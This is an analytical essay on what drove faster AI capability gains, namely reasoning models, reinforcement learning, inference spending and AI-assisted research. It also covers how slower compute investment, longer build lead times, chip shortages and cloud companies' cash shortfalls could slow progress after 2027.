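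DeepSeek's models show how much a small amount of extra training compute could achieve. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and that turning it into the reasoning model R1 took another 6 × 10²³, or 18 percent more. R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3 on the ECI. If a tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 to 15 points, as in the earlier examples, 18 percent more would normally add about one point.

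Reinforcement learning can't keep growing this fast, because it soon takes up much of the training budget. The table shows how much each tenfold increase adds to that budget if pre-training stays the same size.

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pre-training | After a tenfold increase | Growth in total training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 10 percent | 9 percent |
| 10 percent | 100 percent | 82 percent |
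| 100 percent | 1,000 percent | 5.5-fold |

A developer can get the compute for the first two steps by moving chips from other work. The third takes about a year at the usual growth rate of training compute. Some developers may have been close to that point in 2025. For Grok 4, released that July, Epoch AI assumed that reinforcement learning used between 10 and 100 percent as much compute as pre-training. Redwood Research guessed in May 2025 that o3's reinforcement learning had already taken about as much chip time as GPT-4's pre-training, and that developers had enough chips for about 30 times more. It thought that a shortage of good practice problems was limiting growth, but that developers would soon fix this.

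The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning also scales poorly. OpenAI published charts with o1 that showed its score on a math contest rising with both reinforcement learning compute and inference compute. Ord estimates from these charts that the score rose about half as much for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute as for the same increase in inference compute. A gain that took 100 times the inference compute would therefore take 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. He adds that much of the benefit comes from teaching models to reason for longer, which makes every answer more expensive. On this view, developers could afford the early gains only because they started with so little reinforcement learning.

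One reply to Ord's argument is that the charts cover a single contest and a single training method, while developers keep improving their methods, practice problems and underlying models. Another is that pre-training also needs ever larger increases in compute for equal gains, and developers paid for those increases for years. Before Ord made his argument, Redwood Research predicted that performance on programming tasks would keep rising fairly smoothly through at least another two or three tenfold increases in compute, but it thought progress might slow once reinforcement learning had used up the spare compute.

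Later ECI scores provide a rough test. If OpenAI had continued to increase reinforcement learning tenfold every four months after o3, it would have used up a 30-fold reserve by about October 2025. But Epoch AI scored Astra at 166 in September 2026, slightly above the trend's projection of 165. Either OpenAI increased reinforcement learning more slowly, or something else kept progress going.

### More inference compute in each test

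Testers usually run reasoning models with a lot of inference compute. The scores in Epoch AI's earlier table come from GPT-5 on its "high" setting, GPT-5.2 on "xhigh" and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 64,000 tokens of thinking. Aigazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method* reports that the ECI now uses each model's strongest result across all its settings. GPT-4 had no such settings, so newer models' scores can rise in a way that GPT-4's could not.

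Pairs of closely related models give some idea of the effect.

| Standard version | ECI | Version with more reasoning | ECI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 144.8 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 3.0 |

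R1 and Qwen's Thinking model were also trained differently, so the first two differences combine the effects of reinforcement learning and extra inference compute. OpenAI's Pro versions better isolate the effect of inference compute, because they mainly give a model more compute for each answer. Their advantage is small but can noticeably change a trend measured over a short period. Progress from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 was 12 points a year, but it rises to almost 17 if GPT-5.5 Pro is used as the endpoint instead.

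*The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of the cost of running benchmarks, found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Meanwhile, the cost of running the leading models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year because they were larger and reasoned at greater length. A fixed budget therefore buys much better performance every year, but record scores exaggerate the improvement because each record costs more than the last.

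Suppose a new record costs five times as much per task as the old one. If the price of that performance then falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year, it will take 8 to 12 months to reach the old record's cost, so the extra spending on inference brings the result forward by only that long. Such spending can add to the yearly trend only while testers keep paying more per task. They can't do so for long at the fastest rate, 18-fold a year, which would raise the cost of a $1 task to $324 in two years.

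Comparing models at a similar cost per task is one way to correct for this. Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes costs with its scores, and its results on coding tasks show how this changes the comparison.

| Model | Cost per coding task | Score relative to GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About $6.20 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $7.09 | 7 points higher |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | About $11.80 | 7 points higher |

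Astra and Fable 5.1 improved on Sol's score by the same amount. A customer who can spend only about $7 per task still gets the whole gain from Astra, but would have to run Fable 5.1 with less reasoning and might lose some of that gain. Comparing scores can also hide progress. On the company's general index, Astra only tied with Fable 5.1, but it cost about 40 percent as much per task.

The o1 charts allow a generous guess at how much inference compute added to the ECI. In those charts, about 100 times as much inference compute raised the math score from roughly 20 to 80 percent. Epoch AI equates a gain of that size on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI with about 13 ECI points, so each tenfold increase in compute would add 6.5. If inference compute per test grew 3-fold to 18-fold a year, it would add 3 to 8 points a year, and the top of that range would explain the whole increase from 6 to 14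 points a year. The true effect is probably smaller, because math benefits more than usual from long reasoning and part of the rising cost comes from larger models.

### AI systems as research labor

AI might suddenly accelerate capability gains by automating AI research, which is one reason Epoch AI's Rosetta Stone study showed how to detect such accelerations. The 2024 speed-up came too early for such automation to be the cause. Researchers began to use coding agents widely only in 2025, and most of the growth in their use is more recent.

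Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. At that rate it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the trend can't last long. The figure measures how much researchers use the agents rather than how much the agents help.

Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads," under human supervision, rose from less than 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. It used its own models to make the ratings. To look for acceleration, the company divides the recent slope of its own version of the ECI by the earlier slope, as the online summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes. It has not found a sustained doubling in its pace of progress, which would be a ratio of 2.

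Estimates of how much AI speeds up the work vary widely. The table uses several that *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) cites.

| Source of estimate | Speed-up of labor | Increase in research effort | Gain in labor productivity per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR study of programmers | 1.04–1.2-fold | 1–6 percent | 0.3–1.3 percent |
| Ryan Greenblatt, private estimate | 1.7-fold | 19 percent | 4 percent |
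| Daniel Kokotajlo, median estimate | 2-fold | 26 percent | 5 percent |
| Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 4-fold | 59 percent | 10 percent |

Most of these are speed-ups of coding, but the table applies them to all research labor, which is a generous assumption. The third column assumes, following Ho and Whitfill, that a 1 percent increase in labor raises research effort by a third of a percent. The last column spreads the speed-up over 14 ECI points, the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released when coding agents were new, and Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026.

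Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research productivity rises 9 percent per ECI point, which is close to the figure in the last row and also relies on the speed-ups that engineers report. If the real speed-up is only twofold, the estimate falls to about 5 percent, much further below the 15 percent needed for progress to keep accelerating on its own. METR thinks its study understates the benefit of AI because people who expected it to help them were less likely to take part. Staff at an AI company could easily overstate the benefit.

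Even below the 15 percent threshold, AI assistance can add a lot to progress. In a simplified version of the model, with other inputs growing as before, if each ECI point raises research productivity by 9 percent, it later yields another 9/15, or 0.6, points. Those yield a further 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 points including the original. At 5 percent, the total is only 1.5. The full effect would take years because each round requires new research and new training runs. Cunningham and colleagues note that a shortage of people, experimental compute or data could weaken it.

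AI assistance has probably had a modest effect so far. Growth in staff and experimental compute was already increasing research effort about threefold a year. Over the 14 months between the two Claude models, the speed-ups in the table would have raised the growth rate of research effort by 1 to 37 percent. If better methods account for about half of the 14 points the ECI gains each year, AI assistance contributes between almost none and 2 of those points.

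### How much each cause could explain

By Astra's release in September 2026, the reasoning trend had reached 165. The non-reasoning trend would have reached 145 if it had continued. That leaves a gap of about 20 points to explain, although the 145 figure is an extrapolation 18 months beyond that trend's data.

Reasoning and the early growth of reinforcement learning could explain about 14 of these points. OpenAI's o1 scored 8.4 points above the non-reasoning line at release. Four months later, o3 scored 10.7 points above it, so ten times as much reinforcement learning had added about 2.3 points beyond the old trend. At the same rate, Redwood Research's 30-fold reserve would add another 3.4 points.

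| Cause | Rough contribution to the 20 points | Can it continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Introducing reasoning, including its extra inference compute | 8 | No, it is a one-time gain |
| Moving available compute to reinforcement learning | 6 | No, after that it can grow only about as fast as total compute |
| Further increases in inference compute per test | Perhaps 3 | Only while testers pay more per task |
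| AI research labor | 0–3 | Yes, and it may grow |

A one-time gain remains but stops adding to the yearly rate. The third row uses GPT-5.5 Pro's advantage over GPT-5.5 as a guide, and the last row assumes up to 2 points a year since early 2025.

The second row is especially uncertain because it depends on the single step from o1 to o3. One more point of improvement in that step would raise the total for the first two rows by about 2.5, and both models' scores are uncertain by more than a point. OpenAI also probably built o3 on a better underlying model than o1's, which would make the contribution of reinforcement learning smaller. Developers could narrow these estimates by publishing how much reinforcement learning they used for each model since o3 and how each model scores at several levels of inference compute.

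## What happens if investment grows more slowly

If developers could no longer raise their budgets so quickly, their models would still improve, but more slowly. How much more slowly depends on whether algorithms keep improving at the same rate. Suppose a developer wants a model with 100 times the effective compute of its current one. Training compute has grown 5-fold a year, and a common estimate for algorithmic efficiency is 3-fold, so effective compute grows 15-fold a year. At that rate, the developer needs log 100 / log 15, or 1.7 years.

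Suppose growth in training compute slows to 2.5-fold a year, about as fast as sales of AI computing power have grown since 2024.

| Growth of training compute per year | Growth of algorithmic efficiency per year | Time to reach 100 times the effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 1.7 years |
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 2.3 years |
| 2.5-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.0 years |
| None | 3-fold | 4.2 years |

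In the third row, algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth. The logarithm of 2.5 is 57 percent of the logarithm of 5, so algorithmic efficiency grows 3^0.57, or 1.9-fold, a year. The wait is then 76 percent longer than in the first row, whatever the original rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithmic progress doesn't slow, the added wait depends heavily on the original rate. With efficiency growing 10-fold a year, the same fall in compute growth would lengthen the wait only from 1.2 years to 1.4.

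### A forecast that ties progress to compute

Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithms slow along with compute, and they work out what this would do to METR's time horizon. They start from two relationships, with growth rates in natural logarithms:

growth of time horizon = s × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

growth of algorithmic efficiency = return to research × growth of experimental compute

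Here s is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises 1 percent. They estimate it at 0.454. The second line is the steady state of the idea-production equation, with experimental compute as the only kind of research effort. They also assume that training and experimental compute keep fixed shares of research compute, so that all three grow at the same rate. Combining the two lines gives:

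growth of time horizon = s × (1 + return to research) × growth of research compute

If s and the return to research stay constant, halving the growth rate of research compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. Ho and Whitfill estimate a return of 0.95 for OpenAI, which makes the multiplier 0.454 × 1.95, or 0.89. Horizons should then grow almost as fast as research compute, and at OpenAI the two grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025.

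Whitfill and colleagues tested whether s is constant on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ in compute but hardly in method. They fitted 30 data points with one slope and a separate intercept for each combination of family and benchmark. Training compute explained 90.6 percent of the remaining variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Because the models also differed in their ratio of training text to model size, they then replaced each model's compute with the least that could have reached the same loss, which raised the figure to 94.9 percent.

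Those figures offer limited reassurance, because the data span about four orders of magnitude of compute, and a straight line fits most rising curves fairly well over so wide a range. When Whitfill and colleagues let s fall as compute grows, the fit improved to 97.2 percent. The test also covers only training compute, so it provides no evidence that algorithmic progress slows when growth in experimental compute slows, the assumption that matters most for the forecast.

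The forecast uses OpenAI's past spending from its tax filings and Epoch AI, and its future spending from company projections that The Information reported in September 2025. It assumes that the amount of compute each dollar buys will keep growing at the rate seen from 2018 to 2025, and that growth after 2030 will continue at the pace projected for 2029 to 2030. Under these assumptions, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that.

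Models would reach a 50 percent success rate on one-month tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. For an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown. If growth halves at the start of 2028, a milestone that was one year away takes two years, and one that was four years away takes eight.

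The shape of the curve matters even more. The slowdown delays one-week tasks by two years if s is constant, but by seven years if s falls, as it does in the curve that fits slightly better.

### How far the assumptions hold

Leaving researchers out of the model barely changes the estimate as long as the researchers are people. Whitfill and colleagues included staff in the model and found that halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. Their formula gives labor a weight of two thirds, whereas Ho and Whitfill gave that weight to compute, but this makes little difference. If research compute grows 3.5-fold a year and staff 1.6-fold, the cut is 42 percent with one weighting and 47 percent with the other.

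The number of AI systems doing research could grow far faster than 1.6-fold a year. The model assumes that experiments, not labor, limit progress, which rules out a runaway acceleration on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast holds only until such an acceleration begins, if it ever does.

Developers can also change how they divide their compute between final training runs and experiments. If final training runs take 10 percent of research compute, raising their share to 20 percent doubles training compute and reduces experimental compute by only a ninth. A developer could use this to hide slower growth in its total compute for about a year.

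The trend is based only on OpenAI's data, because OpenAI has the longest record of both compute and horizons. Its models also benefited from research that other organizations paid for, including the Transformer. If OpenAI's compute growth slowed but its rivals' didn't, progress in its models would probably slow less than the formula implies. The forecast fits better if compute growth slows across the whole industry at the same time.

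### What has happened since the forecast

Measured horizons have grown faster than the trend. GPT-5's horizon was 214 minutes on METR's revised tasks in August 2025. The trend that Whitfill and colleagues used, a doubling every seven months, would have brought the best horizon to about 7 hours by March 2026, but METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Measurement error could be just large enough to explain the gap, since the upper end of METR's interval for GPT-5 is 480 minutes, and doubling that gives 16 hours.

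The 2033 date looks too late given the higher starting point of 16 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. At seven months per doubling, models would reach one-month tasks in early 2028. OpenAI's projected compute growth begins to slow at about that time, so the slowdown would barely delay this milestone. At four months per doubling, the pace between late 2024 and late 2025, models would reach one-month tasks in spring 2027.

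Horizon growth nearly doubled after 2024. Under the formula, this could happen only if growth in research compute nearly doubled too, which nobody has shown. The introduction of reasoning models probably brought a one-time gain that the formula doesn't include. Once that gain is exhausted, horizons might again grow in step with compute, but researchers can't test this until compute growth falls.

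OpenAI has since enlarged its plans. A September 2025 headline in The Information referred to a "$350 billion computing cost problem." According to Stan (2026), OpenAI told investors in February 2026 to expect a compute bill of about $600 billion, and by July its presentation put the bill at $856 billion (*OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Other press reports give $750 billion through 2030 (鲍 and 张, *OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*).

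Even the largest of these totals implies slower growth than OpenAI has had. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026. The table assumes that each total covers 2026 through 2030, that spending starts at $50 billion and grows by the same percentage every year, and that each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing as the year before.

| Total compute bill | Growth of spending per year | Growth of compute per year |
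|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | 45 percent | 2.2-fold |
| $750 billion | 57 percent | 2.3-fold |
| $856 billion | 64 percent | 2.5-fold |

OpenAI's compute grew about 4-fold a year in 2024 and 2025. If that fell to 2.5-fold a year, the logarithmic growth rate would drop by about a third. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a seven-month doubling time would then lengthen to nearly eleven months.

OpenAI's near-term budget also suggests slower growth in spending. The company expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, while its annual revenue triples between those years to $105 billion, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). Adding revenue to the cash it uses up suggests total spending of about $80 billion in 2026 and $145 billion in 2027, a 1.8-fold increase. That is well below the recent 3-fold growth in its compute spending,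 and it depends on revenue tripling as expected.

### Longer lead times

Larger investments in compute take longer to carry out. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that this alone would slow growth, and estimated the time between deciding to invest and using what was built for investments of several sizes.

| Investment in compute | What the developer depends on | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
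| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data center | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Lead times lengthen by roughly a year for each tenfold increase in compute. This slows growth if investors want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next. They can find out within months for a rented cluster, but may wait five years for a new chip factory. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute, then worth more than $15 billion, would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030 if it kept growing 2.2-fold a year, but around 2035 with the longer lead times.

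The size of the effect is a guess. Elsewhere in the same article, Epoch AI expects eight months per tenfold increase but says that four months is plausible. Builders can also finish faster than usual. xAI finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days, while a project of that size typically takes one to two years.

The bigger doubt is whether investors wait to see what one step earns before funding the next. When Anthropic amended its prospectus in the autumn of 2026, it had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Only about $70 billion of that was due within a year, so Anthropic had ordered several future steps before seeing what the current one would earn. OpenAI's planned spending of $50 billion for 2026 was about three times what it spent in 2025, which also exceeds the 2.2-fold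 rate in Epoch AI's projection.

Because AI companies order compute far in advance, a cutback in investment takes time to affect new models. Anthropic books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and training and testing a model takes several more months. If investors had lost confidence at the end of 2026, the first models trained with noticeably less compute might not have appeared until 2028.

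### The limit on run length

Training compute has grown partly because training runs have lengthened, but they can't keep lengthening for much longer. Epoch AI finds that run length for leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects run length to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

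The limit exists because waiting has advantages. A developer that starts later gets better chips and better methods. Suppose it wants a model by a fixed date and can't upgrade during the run. Starting L years before that date gives it L years of training, but with chips and methods that are L years old. If chips and methods together improve at a rate g, in natural logarithms per year, the result is proportional to:

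L × e^(−gL)

The best length for a training run is 1/g years, where g is the sum of the natural logs of the annual growth factors for algorithms and computing per dollar. Epoch AI uses 3-fold growth for algorithms and 1.35-fold for computing per dollar, so g is 1.10 + 0.30, or 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. If algorithms improved 10-fold a year, the best length would be 4.6 months, and some developers' runs might already be longer than that. If they improved 1.9-fold a year, runs of about 13 months would be worthwhile, which would slightly soften a slowdown.

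If training runs stopped getting longer and nothing made up for it, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year (5 / 1.4) rather than 5-fold. A developer could make up the difference by using more chips in each run, at one site or across several. Growth would then depend more on the supply of chips and power.

### Chips, power and building sites

Chips were already in short supply in 2026. 鲍 and 张 report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company could meet only about 70 percent of demand. They also cite Broadcom's warning that the availability of land, power and finished buildings would determine when new capacity could start operating. Most of the 6 gigawatts of capacity that OpenAI had contracted from Oracle was still under development.

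If Huang's figure is right, filling every order would have raised shipments about 1.4-fold. Chip sales growing 2.5-fold a year increase by that much in less than five months. A shortage of this size delays developers but doesn't stop growth. It also shows that developers in 2026 were short of chips rather than customers. Anthropic, for example, had to buy $5 billion of extra computing at short notice.

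Construction delays have also begun to affect company forecasts. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its planned capital expenditure for 2026 by only about 3 percent, from $175 billion to $170 billion, because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late.

### Spending that outruns cash

The cloud companies have paid for most of the buildout with money from their other businesses, and that money is running short. Epoch AI found that capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew about 70 percent a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, while their cash from operations grew 23 percent a year. If those trends continued, capital expenditure would exceed cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026.

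Spending overtook cash from operations roughly when Epoch AI's trend implied it would. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than their operations brought in that quarter, compared with a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which draws on the Financial Times. Microsoft still had a surplus of $18.6 billion, too little to offset the others' shortfall. Meta ran short a year earlier than the trend implied. Alphabet had already run short in the second quarter, for the first time in its 22 years as a public company, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026).

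A company that runs short of cash can keep investing by borrowing or selling shares. All five companies were still profitable, partly because accountants spread the cost of a data center over its life. Alphabet planned to raise $85 billion by selling securities, and Meta $95 billion. But this makes the buildout depend on investors, who cut the value of the four largest spenders by almost $900 billion after the third-quarter results. The older businesses were weakening too. Alphabet's advertising sales grew at their slowest pace in five quarters, and sales at Amazon's online stores grew only 2 percent, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026).

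None of this had reduced spending by the end of October. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' third-quarter capital expenditure at more than $210 billion, up 84 percent from a year earlier. Their combined spending plans for 2026 had risen from about $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion. Alphabet told investors to expect significantly more in 2027, and SpaceX planned to increase its spending from $88 billion to $278 billion.

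Analysts expect growth to slow sharply after that. The spending column below comes from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The last column multiplies each year's growth by 1.49, assuming that computing per dollar keeps improving at that rate and chips keep the same share of spending.

| Year | Capital expenditure | Growth of spending | Growth of computing power bought |
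|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $416 billion | 1.7-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 2026 | $777 billion | 1.9-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 2027 | $1.1 trillion | 1.4-fold | 2.1-fold |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | 1.1-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 2029 | $1.1 trillion | 0.9-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 2030 | $1.2 trillion | 1.1-fold | 1.6-fold |

The figure for 2025 is close to the 2.5-fold growth in chip sales that Epoch AI measured, so the method seems reasonable. The method suggests that annual purchases of computing power would keep growing even with flat budgets, but much more slowly than in 2026. The estimates for later years are very uncertain, since the companies raised their 2026 plans by more than a tenth within ten months.

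Bank of America's estimate for 2027 is similar, at up to $1.16 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The companies would then need about $163 billion more than their operations generate.

### Why developers may keep growing anyway

The main argument against an early slowdown is that AI companies' revenue is growing quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Their revenue had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025, so growth sped up as the companies got larger, which is very unusual. More revenue pays for more compute, which produces better models that bring in more revenue.

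That growth may already have peaked. You and Bye note that the combined figure nearly doubled in the first quarter but took about four months to double again. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion and then to $16.8 billion. The last increase was 45 percent, which would still multiply revenue more than fourfold in a year if repeated every quarter. But Anthropic has committed to computing costs that only much larger revenue could cover, and it would struggle to pay them if growth kept slowing.

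Lenders have been willing to fund AI compute before the revenue arrives. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt funding a buildout that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. About $34.5 billion went to Google's TPU chips and $15.2 billion to five data centers. Separate companies borrowed the money and own the equipment, and Anthropic's lease payments cover the debt. Broadcom promised to absorb most of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying, and Google gave similar support for the data centers. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute.

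The guarantees clearly made borrowing cheaper. Investors accepted 5.75 percent interest on most of the debt that Broadcom backed but wanted 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion that it didn't back, though part of the difference reflects who gets repaid first. But suppliers can't guarantee unlimited amounts, and the $50 billion is small compared with the $895 billion that Anthropic has since committed to spend. The case study is therefore good evidence about 2026 and 2027 but weaker evidence about later years.

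Anthropic can also sell shares. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company proposes to sell 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. Together with the $132 billion it already held in cash and short-term investments, that would cover the next year's $70 billion of commitments more than twice over.

Developers can also keep taking a larger share of the world's chips for a few years. In 2026, for example, Anthropic rented all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Once developers can't increase their share any further, global capital expenditure on AI would have to more than double every year to sustain 4-fold growth, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

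The leading developers' compute could therefore keep growing quickly through 2027 even if the supply of new chips slows. OpenAI's forecast already includes some slowing. The company expects "low double-digit" gigawatts of power capacity in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2025, down from 3-fold.

### Whether AI research labor can make up the difference

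Toby Ord, who has criticized the returns from reinforcement learning, expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027. Others think AI systems will do enough of the research to prevent this. In about half of Tadepalli's simulations, for instance, progress could sustain itself without more staff or chips, though the simulations left out the compute used for experiments.

Adding labor to Whitfill and colleagues' formula gives an estimate of how much AI would have to contribute to make up for slower compute growth. Suppose research compute has been growing 3.5-fold a year and research labor 1.6-fold, and compute has two thirds of the weight in research effort. If the logarithmic growth rate of compute then halves, so that compute grows 1.9-fold a year, horizons grow at 53 percent of their old pace. To restore the old pace, research labor, human and AI together, would have to grow about 40-fold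 every year.

AI labor also runs on chips, so a compute slowdown limits it too. If developers give AI labor a constant share of their compute, that compute grows 1.9-fold a year. If the cost of a given level of AI performance also falls 10-fold a year, the fast end of one recent estimate, AI labor grows about 19-fold a year. Once AI did nearly all the research work, horizons would then grow at 89 percent of their old pace.

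While people still do most of the work, the same growth in AI labor adds much less to total labor. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. The calculation also assumes that extra labor can partly replace missing experiments. If researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, even a 40-fold increase in labor would do little to restore the old pace.
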